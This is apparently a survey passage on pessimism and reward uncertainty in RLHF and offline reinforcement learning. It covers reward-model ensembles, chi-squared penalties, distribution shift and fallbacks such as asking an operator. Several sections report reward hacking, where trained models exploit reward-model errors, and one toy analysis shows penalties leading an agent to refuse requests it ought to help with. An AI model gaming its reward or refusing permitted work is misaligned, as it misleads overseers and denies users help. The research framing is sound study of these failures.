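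*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three rules from one formula, $-\beta\ln\mathbb{E}[e^{-r/\beta}]$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty and the average is over plausible rewards $r$. When $\beta$ is large, the formula gives the average score. As $\beta$ falls, it first subtracts a penalty of about the variance divided by $2\beta$, and as $\beta$ approaches zero it gives the lowest score. A weaker KL penalty therefore calls for more pessimism about the reward.

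Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and ensembles of five much smaller models. In the main best-of-$n$ tests, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% over a typical single model, and by about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With those label errors, simple averaging still led to over-optimisation, but the pessimistic rules did not.

Under reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced over-optimisation, but preventing it entirely also required a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. With a single reward model and noisy labels, preventing over-optimisation required a coefficient of 0.2, which significantly reduced performance. Combining pessimism with a KL penalty therefore works better than using a KL penalty alone.

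### Errors that every model shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using mostly human judgements. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times per task as a reward model. The 25 reward models for each task and size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But in two of the three tasks, two reward models pretrained with different seeds chose different answers from the same 16 more than half the time.

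Ensembles of reward models did better than single reward models, and ensembles whose members were pretrained differently did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Using the lowest score in the ensemble as the reward did worse than using the average, the median, or the average minus the standard deviation. But no ensemble eliminated reward hacking, in which the trained model exploits errors in the reward. Training for factual accuracy produced summaries that were too short, training for summary quality produced long-winded ones, and training for helpfulness produced formulaic answers.

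Coste and colleagues used labels from another model, which may partly explain their better results. If people tend to prefer longer answers, every reward model trained on their judgements may learn to overrate length.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared errors matter. Suppose each of $J$ models has errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the correlation between any two models' errors is $\rho$. The error of their average then has variance

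$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

If five models each have error variance $\sigma^2$ and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their average error is $0.6\sigma^2$, and adding more models cannot bring it below $0.5\sigma^2$. The paper also bounds how far, on average, the best-scoring answer's score can exceed its quality. Using these five models instead of one lowers the bound by about 23%, whereas five independent models would lower it by 55%.

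Disagreement among reward models also doesn't measure the error they share. If every model overrates confident answers by the same amount, the scores look exactly as they would if confident answers really were better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no one can distinguish these cases from the scores alone. A developer needs outside evidence, such as results from a program that checks answers.

Shared pretraining is one reason models make the same errors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) compares models that share a pretrained base with models that have separate ones. Suppose each base has an independent 10% chance of making every model built on it wrong about a question, and the models are otherwise right. Five models built on one base would all be wrong 10% of the time, compared with 0.001% for five built on separate bases. Fine-tuning again generally can't fix an error that comes from the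 base.

Full copies of a reward model take up a lot of space, which pushes developers towards sharing most of one model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses one frozen copy of a small reward model with ten small output layers trained on top. This takes up about 9 gigabytes, compared with about 90 for ten full copies. The method captures uncertainty about how to weigh the model's features but misses any error in the features themselves.

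Other researchers look for uncertainty estimates that need no ensemble. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains a reward model to give a calibrated range for each answer's score and uses the range in GRPO. Guarantees for such ranges normally assume that new answers resemble those used for calibration, but optimisation produces answers that differ from them. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares existing ways of estimating reward uncertainty and describes itself as only a first step towards a principled approach.

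### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, avoid measuring uncertainty altogether. Their method, PET, fine-tunes an ordinary reward model $r$ to minimise

$$\big[V_r(\pi_r)-V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]+\beta\,L_D(r)$$

Here $V_r(\pi)$ is the average score that $r$ gives to policy $\pi$. $\pi_r$ is best-of-$n$ sampling using $r$ to score the answers, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ usually imitates the answers in the dataset. $L_D$ measures how badly $r$ predicts the human comparisons.

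The bracket lowers the scores of answers the reward model would select and raises those of ordinary answers, much as CQL does with Q-values. The last term limits how far scores can fall where people have compared answers. It doesn't limit the scores of unfamiliar answers in this way, so they can fall further.

Under standard assumptions, best-of-$n$ sampling with the new reward model does about as well as it would with any other reward model whose choices the dataset covers. On a task of summarising forum posts, fine-tuning the reward model raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. Xu and colleagues then used it for reinforcement learning with no KL penalty. The assistant moved far from the dataset's answers but generally matched or beat DPO and a chi-squared method described below. This is good evidence that distance from familiar text isn't harmful in itself,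 but it comes from only two tasks, summaries and film reviews.

### A stronger penalty than KL

Pessimistic offline methods can guarantee good results if the data cover just one good policy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that a KL penalty is too weak to provide this guarantee, but a chi-squared divergence penalty can provide it.

Let $\rho=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the factor by which training has changed an answer's probability. The KL penalty for that answer is $\beta\ln\rho$, and the chi-squared penalty is $\beta\rho$. If training has made the answer 100 times as likely, the penalties are $4.6\beta$ and $100\beta$. If it has made the answer 10,000 times as likely, they are $9.2\beta$ and $10{,}000\beta$.

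The ratio matters because it reflects how much evidence there is about an answer. Suppose the data contain 10,000 answers from the reference model, and the new policy always gives an answer that the reference gave 1% of the time. The ratio is 100, and the data contain about 100 examples of that answer. At a ratio of 10,000, there is about one example, so the standard error of the answer's estimated reward is ten times as large, while the KL penalty is only twice as large.

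More generally, let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's typical error on the reference model's answers, and let $C$ be the average of $\rho$ over the new policy's answers. The error on the new policy's answers is at most of the order of $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$. The chi-squared penalty subtracts $\beta C$, and

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C}-\beta C\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta}$$

The penalty therefore offsets all but a fixed amount of the possible overestimate, however far the policy moves. If the penalty grows only with the logarithm of $C$, the remaining overestimate has no fixed limit.

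Huang and colleagues turned this into an algorithm, χPO, by replacing $\ln\rho$ in DPO's objective with $\rho+\ln\rho$. They illustrate the difference with four possible answers. The reference model gives the first, which has a reward of 0.5, half the time. The second is also common but has a reward of 0, and the other two are very rare, with rewards of 1 and 0. The data may well contain neither rare answer, so the reward model could confuse them. If it does, then with 1,000 examples and $\beta=0.072$, DPO would produce the worthless rare answer about half the time, and χPO about 0.4% of the time. A somewhat stronger KL penalty would mostly fix this example, but they construct another in which DPO fails at every penalty strength.

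The guarantee assumes that a single reward function explains people's preferences, that the set of possible policies includes the best one under the penalty, and that the reference model generated the answers people compared. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can give such a guarantee when no single reward function explains the preferences.

That last assumption often fails, because developers train small models on answers from other companies' systems, whose probabilities they can't see. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, PEPO, that doesn't need it. PEPO splits the comparisons into several parts and trains a DPO-style policy on each. In simplified form, it gives each answer the lowest probability that any of these policies gives it, then rescales the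 results to add up to 1.

PEPO resembles the pessimistic imitator, but it doesn't ask a person when the policies disagree. It draws an answer from one policy, accepts it with a probability that depends on how far the others agree, and repeats until it accepts one. If we take the lowest probability any policy gives each answer and these add up to 0.2, this takes five draws on average. Barla and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee only for finite lists of prompts and answers. In tests, PEPO improved on DPO for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and also worked well for one with 34 billion. All the policies start from the same language model, so they can still share its errors.

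### Does conservative training make reward hacking worse?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, argue that conservative offline training can backfire when online training follows. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open language model, with DPO on general preference data, using KL strengths $\beta$ of 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379. They then trained each version online to solve school maths problems. The reward was the average score from three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models, and they measured true performance by the share of correct answers.

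The damage from reward hacking was measured by dividing the reward and the accuracy by their starting values, then adding up the gap between them over the run, counting it only when the reward was ahead.

| Strength of offline KL penalty | Damage | Average disagreement among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The paper's explanation is that a strong penalty makes the assistant's answers less varied, the reward models disagree more on those answers, and online training exploits the disagreement. The measurements give this little support. The three offline models had almost the same entropy, a measure of variety, at 0.81 to 0.82. The most conservative version became slightly more varied during online training, and its answers were closer to the reward models' training data. The formal argument is also inconsistent, because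 the paper states that entropy falls as $\beta$ rises, but the derivative in its appendix has the opposite sign.

The damage figures are also hard to trust. The gap was negative for most of training, and for the least conservative version it reached about minus three million. This could happen if the first batch had no correct answers. The formula would then divide later accuracy by a tiny constant, so any later success would produce a hugely negative gap, which would not be counted in the damage measure. The low figure of 31.1 may therefore reflect the calculation more than the training.

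The strength of the online penalty also depended on $\beta$, so the experiment can't separate the effect of conservative offline training from that of the online penalty. It covers three settings and one model family, without error bars. If $\beta$ had no effect, three results would still fall in increasing order one time in six. The paper recommends keeping $\beta$ below about 1.08, but that limit comes from a curve with three free parameters fitted to three points.

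### Pessimism hidden in methods that work

Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think*, studied training a model on answers from an older copy of itself. Large developers often do this because generating answers is slow. Two recent methods, A*-PO and OAPL, learn from these answers without correcting for their age. In theory, both methods aim for the same policy as a KL penalty would.

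Sakhi and colleagues show that such methods actually aim for a policy that satisfies

$$\ln\rho+\tau\rho=\frac{A}{\beta}$$

where $\rho$ is again the change in an answer's probability, now relative to the older copy. $A$ is the answer's advantage, which is roughly how far its reward exceeds a baseline for the same question. The number $\tau$ depends on how the method calculates that baseline. At $\tau=0$ the policy is the usual KL one, and an answer with $A/\beta=10$ becomes 22,000 times as likely. At $\tau=1$ the left-hand side is the same expression as in χPO, and the answer becomes only about 8 times as likely. A negative $\tau$ makes the policy more aggressive than the KL one.

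The formula in OAPL's theory gives a negative $\tau$ in all but trivial cases. In practice, however, OAPL calculates the advantage with a larger $\beta$ than it uses for the penalty, which pushes $\tau$ back towards positive values. This adjustment makes the method work and also makes it more pessimistic. Sakhi and colleagues propose a simpler rule that sets the advantage to the reward minus the group's average plus $\beta$, and they prove that it keeps $\tau$ at 1 or more.

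They tested the rule on Qwen3-8B with maths problems, generating four answers per question. When the answers came from a copy of the model 32 updates old, their rule stayed stable with $\beta$ at 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. OAPL's formula became unstable at small values, and its answers lost variety and accuracy. Their rule was also more stable than OAPL's with copies 128 and 256 updates old.

The paper shows these results only as curves, for one model and one kind of task. The comparison also used OAPL's formula with a single $\beta$, without the adjustment its developers make in practice. The experiments therefore support the claim that pessimism stabilises this kind of training, but they don't show that the new rule beats OAPL as people use it.

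The two papers study different uncertainties, so their results don't conflict. In Sakhi and colleagues' experiments, the problems have checkable answers, and the danger is that the model learns too much from a few outdated samples. Pessimism limits each update where that danger arises. In Sahoo and colleagues' experiment, the danger comes from faulty reward models during online training, but the version with the strongest penalty was conservative mainly in staying close to a reference model. Its online reward was a plain average, with no deduction for disagreement. Even if their result holds up, it would show only that staying close to a reference offline can't replace pessimism about the reward online. A direct test would subtract the disagreement from the online reward and compare the damage.

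### Cautious training and cautious behaviour

These penalties affect which answers training reinforces, but they don't by themselves make the finished assistant cautious. If developers discard the reward models after training, the assistant has no estimate of how much those models disagree when a user asks for something unusual.

A pessimistic reward could make an assistant less likely to admit doubt. Suppose several reward models all give a confident answer 0.7, but their scores for a request for more information range from 0.2 to 1.4, with an average of 0.8. Using the lowest score would train the assistant to answer confidently, even if asking was better. A developer who can reliably reward good questions doesn't need an uncertainty penalty to train an assistant to ask them.

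Some methods apply pessimism when the assistant is in use. Best-of-$n$ sampling with an ensemble scores several candidate answers to each request, but it returns the highest-scoring one even if every score is low. PEPO checks agreement before it accepts an answer and draws another if it finds disagreement. To act cautiously, an assistant would also need a rule for when to stop and ask.

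## What happens to learned caution when the world changes?

Guarantees for cautious offline methods usually assume that the agent will act in the environment that produced its data. Ni and colleagues note that the dynamics, rewards or task may change after data collection ends, and they list guarantees under such changes as an open problem. Without such a guarantee, a cautious agent can confidently keep taking a harmful action.

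### Confidence in an outdated action

Suppose options A, B and C are treatments, and bacteria become resistant to A, so its true success rate falls from 0.60 to 0.20. The table adds a fourth treatment, D, which nobody in the record tried. The true rates are assumptions.

| Option | Trials | Pessimistic score | True rate before | True rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
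| B | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| C | 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

A's score stays at 0.55 after the change because it depends only on the recorded data. The agent therefore keeps choosing A and succeeds 35 percentage points less often than it would with B. The proof that pessimism works assumes that each option's true success rate differs from its recorded rate by no more than the penalty. A's penalty is 0.05, but its two rates now differ by 0.40. Ten thousand more trials from before the change would cut the penalty to about 0.01 without reducing that difference.

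Other cautious methods fail in the same way. A makes up 79% of the record, so a behaviour constraint favours it and CQL hardly lowers its value. An ensemble of networks trained on those 400 trials will estimate similar values for A, so penalising differences between their estimates won't help either.

An agent that adds new outcomes to the record will eventually detect the change, but slowly, because it averages them with the old ones. If A now succeeds in exactly one trial out of five, its score falls below B's after 147 more trials. With 4,000 old trials of A instead of 400, this would take about 2,090, so a larger old record makes the agent keep using a treatment for longer after it starts to work less often.

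### Missing actions and unfamiliar states

When the agent finally gives up on A, it moves to B, although D would now succeed 80% of the time. Ignoring D didn't hurt the agent's results before the change. Deleting the outdated trials of A would make the agent switch to B sooner but would never lead it to D, because the record has no evidence about D. Someone has to try D to get that evidence, which is reasonable only if the agent can recover from a bad result.

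A change can also bring the agent into states that are missing from the data. CQL's lower bound doesn't cover these states. *Dealing with the Unknown* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2021) extends pessimism to them with a method called PessORL, which penalises high values at these states so that the learned value is a lower bound on the true value everywhere. The penalty is meant to lead the agent back to familiar states. For example, if a familiar next state has a learned value of 30 and an unfamiliar one has 50, the agent heads for the unfamiliar one. If the penalty lowers the unfamiliar state's value to 10, the agent chooses the familiar one instead. On benchmark tasks, PessORL did better than methods that are pessimistic only about unfamiliar actions.

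Penalizing unfamiliar states works if the agent can return to familiar ones, as a robot can when it drifts off its usual path. But if a hospital starts to receive patients with a new disease, no treatment will make them resemble the patients in the training data. Subtracting the same amount from the value of every state these patients could reach also leaves the ranking of treatments unchanged. Familiar states may even become dangerous, as when a road floods after the agent has learned to drive on it.

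Unfamiliar states cause problems for offline methods even when the environment hasn't changed. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) attributes much of these methods' weak performance to policies that generalise poorly to states outside the data. Training on lower-quality data with wider coverage often helped.

### New levels of the same games

*The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2024) tested offline methods on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with levels generated by a program. Each method learned from a million steps of expert play on 200 levels of a game, then played 100 new levels with different layouts and dynamics but the same rewards. The table compares imitation with CQL on five of the games, with results averaged over five random seeds.

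| Game | Imitation, training levels | Imitation, new levels | CQL, training levels | CQL, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 12.36 | 7.85 | 6.98 | 2.21 |
| Heist | 7.78 | 2.42 | 3.74 | 0.44 |
| Maze | 9.00 | 4.46 | 7.34 | 3.04 |
| BossFight | 7.16 | 5.87 | 8.57 | 8.13 |
| StarPilot | 20.91 | 17.69 | 26.36 | 22.42 |

On new levels, imitation scored higher than CQL, BCQ and implicit Q-learning in 12 of the 16 games, although some of the leads were tiny. It also scored higher in the same 12 games when half of the data came from a player about half as good as the expert. This is surprising because offline reinforcement learning usually benefits from mixed data. But when Mediratta and colleagues trained and tested on a single level with mixed data, the offline methods matched or beat imitation in most games.

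The results don't show that caution in particular fails on new levels. Imitation is also a very conservative method, and in the games where it did better than CQL, CQL was usually behind on the training levels too. With mixed data, the average drop from training levels to new ones was similar for all methods. Much of the difficulty seems to come from learning from many levels at once. On average, an agent trained online still did better on new levels than any offline method.

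Variety in the data helped much more than quantity. Raising the number of training levels from 200 to as many as 100,000, with the total fixed at a million steps, greatly improved scores on new levels. Collecting ten million steps from the same 200 levels barely improved those scores.

The ranking of methods also depends on the tasks. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments with teams of agents and data of mixed quality. In each of four groups of tasks, an offline reinforcement learning method beat imitation on tasks held back from training.

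Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, argue that the pattern of pessimism matters more than its amount. In their example, a two-jointed arm has to reach the centre of a circle. Its shoulder sits at one of four points on the circle, 90 degrees apart, during training, and can sit anywhere during testing. The right movement depends only on the arm's pose relative to the centre. If pessimism lowers the values of movements in the same way at all four points, a network can still learn this rule. But if the data for one point lack certain movements, pessimism lowers their values only there, and the network may learn that the right movement depends on where the shoulder is.

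Weltevrede and colleagues prove that pessimism of the first sort can be arbitrarily strong without harming performance at new positions, as long as the best action's value stays far enough above the others. They also prove that a much milder but uneven pessimism does worse in some problems. The proofs apply to infinitely wide networks that copy a given set of values. In experiments with ordinary networks and 50 random seeds, performance at new positions stayed close to the best possible even when the pessimism was ten times the maximum return. They therefore suggest training the policy to act consistently across rotated versions of the same situation.

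This depends on knowing what stays the same. The new shoulder positions come from the same distribution as the training ones, and the same rule works for all of them. But when bacteria become resistant, the agent has to abandon a rule that held throughout its record.

### Changed bodies and changed physics

*ODRL* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark in which the environment's dynamics change. Its 122 tasks alter the friction or gravity acting on a simulated robot, restrict its joints, resize parts of its body or move the walls of a maze. Friction and gravity range from a tenth to five times their original strength. The agent gets plenty of data from the original environment and a little from the changed one. In the main comparison, it could take a million steps in the original environment and 100,000 in the changed one. This makes the test easier than one in which the agent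 gets no data from the changed environment beforehand.

In that comparison, none of the methods did well on every kind of change, and all of them failed in the altered mazes. Training a standard algorithm on mixed data from both environments often worked as well as methods designed to handle the difference.

Lyu and colleagues also varied the quality of the original data on two tasks, a four-legged robot under five times normal gravity and a two-legged walker with half the friction. Expert data did not reliably improve results after the change. With expert data, methods with a CQL-style penalty could beat methods that imitate the recorded actions. A plausible explanation is that imitation ties the agent to the exact movements that suited the old conditions, while a penalty on values leaves more room for the new data to change those movements.

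The size of the change was a poor predictor of how hard it was to handle. For example, when the four-legged robot's ankle range was cut from 40 degrees to 8, almost every method could handle it. Performance in the original environment was also a poor predictor of performance after the change. Some methods did well before the change and badly after it, and one did the reverse. Each observation comes from only a couple of tasks, but both matter to developers, who usually have to choose a method by testing it in the environment they already know.

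### Planning for a set of changed worlds

One remedy is to prepare for changes in advance. Distributionally robust offline learning estimates the environment's dynamics $\hat P$ from the record, then looks for the policy with the best worst case over all dynamics within some distance of that estimate:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{U}_\rho}J_P(\pi),\qquad \mathcal{U}_\rho=\{P:\;d(P,\hat P)\le\rho\}$$

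Here $J_P(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ under dynamics $P$, $d$ measures distance between distributions, and $\rho$ is the largest change the designer wants to prepare for. Ordinary pessimism has a similar worst-case objective, but it covers only environments consistent with the recorded data, so its set of environments shrinks as data accumulate. More data need not shrink $\mathcal{U}_\rho$, because no amount of old data can rule out a future change.

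The policy's guarantee holds only if the set contains the change that occurs. Suppose the designer allows A's success rate to fall by 0.10 and B's by 0.05. Subtracting these amounts lowers the pessimistic scores to 0.45 for A and 0.40 for B, so the agent still picks A. Its calculated minimum success rate is 0.45, but the actual rate is 0.20. If the designer allows a fall of 0.40 for A, its score drops to 0.15 and the agent picks B. While A still works, picking B gives a success rate 0.05 lower than picking A would. An allowance of 0.20 for A would also lead the agent to pick B, but only by luck, since the actual change would lie outside the set.

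Even a set that contains the change may not help. If the designer doesn't know which treatment will stop working and allows for a fall of 0.40 in all of them, A scores 0.15, B scores 0.05 and C scores zero, so the agent still prefers A. Robustness helps only if the designer knows that some options are more vulnerable than others, or if the agent has a fallback that the change can't affect.

The choice of distance also determines which changes the set can contain. If $d$ is the KL divergence of the new dynamics from the old, the set includes the fall in A's success rate once $\rho$ reaches about 0.34 nats. But if a contaminated batch of the drug caused a reaction that no patient had ever had, and the estimate gave that reaction zero probability, a KL set would exclude the change for any finite $\rho$. A set based on total variation distance could include it.

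### Forgetting old data

An agent that keeps receiving feedback can give old data less weight. If it keeps only the latest 100 trials of each option, A starts with a score of 0.50. Each new trial at the lower success rate replaces an old one and reduces the score by 0.004 on average, so A falls below B after 13 trials instead of 147. The drawback is that penalties are larger when nothing has changed, because the agent never has more than 100 trials per option.

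Forgetting works badly with pessimism if the agent keeps only its latest 100 decisions, regardless of which option it chose. After 100 uses of A in a row, no evidence about B remains, so B's score is zero. If A's success rate then falls to 0.20, its score eventually settles at 0.10, which is still the highest. The agent has correctly learned that A is bad but considers everything else worse. To avoid this, it has to try the other options occasionally, which a pessimistic agent doesn't do by itself.

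How much an agent should forget depends on how fast the world changes and whether old conditions return. For example, an agent that discards each winter's data before the next has to relearn how to handle snow every year.

### Forecasting a change in the sensors

If a change follows a pattern, the agent can try to predict it. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (Ada, Martius and colleagues, 2025) tested this on robots that misread their own state. In a maze, for example, the robot might perceive itself several steps north of its real position. The error stays constant within an episode but changes between episodes, following real-world time series. The dynamics and rewards do not change.

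FORL uses two models. One forecasts possible values of the current error from errors in past episodes. The other, trained only on the original record, infers where the robot could be from its recent movements. If the robot moves north three times and then hits a wall, it must have started three steps south of a wall. For each measurement, FORL picks the forecast error that places the robot closest to a position consistent with its movements.

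The table shows average scores over five time series, with five random seeds for each. The uncorrected policy comes from an offline method that stays near recorded behaviour.

| Task | No correction | Forecast only | Forecast and noise filter | FORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 10.0 | 37.2 | 34.6 | 74.1 |
| Large maze | 3.5 | 7.1 | 12.1 | 38.8 |
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 18.9 | 42.1 | 40.1 | 48.7 |
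| Kitchen tasks | 13.8 | 18.1 | 16.7 | 21.3 |

A bad forecast can be worse than none. For one of the time series, forecasting alone reduced the score in the large maze from 16.2 to 2.4. Checking the forecast against the robot's own movements raised the score to 42.9. Even when past errors were not revealed, the movement model alone scored about two and a half times as much as the uncorrected policy.

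In the experiments, RORL's robustness set missed the change. RORL is an offline method designed to withstand corrupted observations, but it averaged 2.8 in the large maze, while TD3+BC averaged 3.0. Its design gave no protection against a large, constant error. Combined with FORL, however, RORL scored 71.9 and TD3+BC 34.4. Forecasting probably reduced the error to a size that RORL could handle.

FORL assumes that the change adds a fixed amount to each measurement. The full method also needs someone to reveal the true errors periodically. It would not help if a treatment stopped working, because the measurements would still be correct but the treatment's effects would have changed.

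### Detecting a change and adapting to it

Many changes follow no predictable pattern, so the agent has to detect them from their effects. A simple detector could check each batch of 20 uses of A and raise an alarm if six or fewer succeed. If A still works 60% of the time, each batch has a 0.65% chance of triggering a false alarm. If A's success rate has fallen to 20%, the first full batch after the change has a 91% chance of triggering an alarm. But over 100 batches with no change, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 48%. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but delay real ones.

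The detector relies on failures, and about 16 would occur in the first full batch after the change. That may be acceptable for a website's recommendations, but it is not acceptable for a drug that kills. The detector also works only if the harm appears in the outcomes the agent observes.

An agent can also adapt just by reading its own history, which researchers call adapting in context. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys this approach. It notes that a longer history usually gives the agent more evidence about its task when the world is fixed, but that in a changing world the same history may be out of date, misleading, or useful again when old conditions return. The agent therefore has to work out which parts of its history still apply.

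Whether the agent can do this depends on which possibilities it considers. Suppose a Bayesian agent knows that A's success rate is either 0.60 or 0.20, and initially thinks both equally likely. Each failure doubles the odds in favour of 0.20, and each success divides them by three. If the agent assumes that the rate never changes, the 400 old trials favour 0.60 so strongly that it needs about 456 new ones to bring the odds back to even. If it always assigns at least a 1% probability to A having recently changed, it needs only about 14. NEUBAY's agent trains in simulators that never change during a run, so it gets no practice at noticing when the world changes.

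Run and Ding classify changes by what changes, how the change unfolds and how visible it is to the agent. They argue that a high average return, or success on new tasks, does not show that an agent can adapt to a changing world. They recommend measuring how quickly the agent recovers after a change and how much outdated history misleads it. Researchers do not yet have a shared standard for reporting such tests.

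### A routine update that became dangerous

Installing the latest version of a program is very common advice, and it is usually good for security. On March 29, 2024, the engineer Andres Freund reported on the oss-security mailing list that recent releases of XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many Linux systems, contained a backdoor. The same day, the United States cybersecurity agency, CISA, advised users to return to an older version.

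An assistant trained before that date would have had good reason to recommend the update, just as the agent had good reason to choose A. But the right action was now to return to an older version, which is rare and usually unwise. Recommending the update was ordinary advice, so a KL penalty would not have discouraged it, and reward models trained on earlier judgements would probably have scored it highly.

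The remedies would have had mixed success here. A robustness set that included malicious code in official releases would have made the assistant distrust every other update too. Forgetting old data would have helped little, because updates in general were still safe. A detector that monitored whether installations succeeded would not have flagged the compromised versions, since they still compressed files. Freund became suspicious because remote logins were using an unusual amount of processor time. An assistant that searched for security warnings before each update could have adapted in context, but only after someone had published one.

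Almost all of the experimental evidence on changed worlds comes from video games and simulated robots. The test closest to an assistant's work is another experiment by Mediratta and colleagues, which used WebShop, a simulated online shop with more than a million real products. An agent reads a request, such as one for water-resistant Bluetooth speakers under 50 dollars, then navigates the site and buys something. The researchers trained agents on 452 human demonstrations and tested them on 500 new requests. Imitation earned a higher average score than CQL and BCQ. BCQ bought exactly the right product slightly more often than imitation did on the training requests, apparently because it bought only when its confidence was high, but it lost that advantage on new requests.

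In WebShop, the agent can read what is different in the text of each request, and the shop itself stays the same. An assistant whose routine has gone out of date may get no such notice. Run and Ding cover language agents only marginally in their survey, where an agent's past actions and their results affect its later decisions. They also warn that a memory may no longer be valid even if it resembles the current task or led to a high reward. An assistant that looks up its most successful past runs could therefore repeat an action that has become harmful. To test this directly, researchers could give an assistant a store of such runs, change the software so that one of the recorded commands does damage, and count how often the assistant uses that command again.

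## Is there a safe choice when everything is unfamiliar?

Pessimism only ranks options, so it can't protect an agent unless at least one of them is acceptable. Suppose three options succeeded at rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in a handful of recorded trials each. If the evidence on all three is equally thin, a penalty of 0.5 on each lowers the scores to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and a pessimistic agent picks the same option as a greedy one.

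In a benchmark, the acceptable option is usually a recorded action that a person or program took before and that allowed the task to continue. An assistant in a new situation may have no such precedent, so it needs a *fallback*, something to do when no option looks safe enough. It can stop, refuse, take a reversible step, or ask a person. Each of these has drawbacks, and how serious they are often determines which choice is the cautious one.

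### What doing nothing costs

Suppose an assistant looks after a server whose disk is filling up, and it finds a folder of old files that, with 90% probability, nobody needs. Deleting the files has a loss of 0 if nobody needs them and 100 if somebody does. Moving them to other storage has a loss of 2 if nobody needs them, and 12 if a program relies on them and fails until someone moves them back. The operator knows whether anyone needs them. Asking has a loss of 3 for the operator's time, plus a fifth of the loss from doing nothing, because the disk keeps filling while the assistant waits.

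The table shows the worst-case cost of each option when doing nothing costs 0, 5 or 50.

| Option | Inaction costs 0 | Inaction costs 5 | Inaction costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the files | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Move the files | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ask the operator | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 5 | 50 |
| Best worst case | Do nothing | Ask | Move |

A worst-case planner does nothing until the loss from inaction exceeds 3.75, asks when that loss is between 3.75 and 45, and moves the files when it is above 45. An agent that minimises average loss never asks. It moves the files once the loss from inaction exceeds 3, which is the average loss from moving them. If the only options were to delete the files or do nothing, the worst-case planner would do nothing and accept a loss of 50, because deleting could lead to a loss of 100. Making more actions reversible would therefore help both agents.

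Many penalties leave out the harm that refusing can do. Refusing is a familiar action, so it carries almost no uncertainty penalty. If the designer also gives it a reward of zero, it always scores about zero. Suppose two requests each offer an estimated gain of 8 and carry a penalty of 10, so helping scores −2. Refusing does the user no harm in the first case and 5 units of harm in the second. A cautious agent should refuse the first request and help with the second, but an agent using these scores refuses both. With a penalty below 8, it helps with both. No penalty that treats the two requests alike can get both right, because they differ only in the harm from refusing, which the designer has set to zero.

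An agent may be familiar with the wording of a refusal without knowing what refusing will lead to. If an assistant stops halfway through moving a database, it may leave some records in the old system and some in the new one, which could be worse than finishing or never starting. The penalty for uncertainty should therefore also apply to the consequences of stopping. If every option then carries a large penalty, the agent has to get information from someone else.

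### Errors that nobody can repair

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, worked out when asking is enough. Their agent has a mentor, as Cohen and Hutter's does, but needs no prior belief about which worlds are possible. At each step $t$ it sees a situation $x_t$ and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks. If it asks, the mentor shows what they would do, and the agent does that. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product

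$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely. Most learning theory requires only that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. An agent could meet that requirement while its total risk kept growing, so it could still be almost certain to fail eventually. Plaut and colleagues instead define regret as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all $T$ steps minus the agent's, and want it to approach zero as $T$ grows. They also want the agent to ask the mentor for help on a share of steps that approaches zero.

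The agent never observes the payoffs, because in practice one sees whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's actions. To apply them elsewhere, it relies on an assumption called *local generalisation*:

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\;\le\;L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

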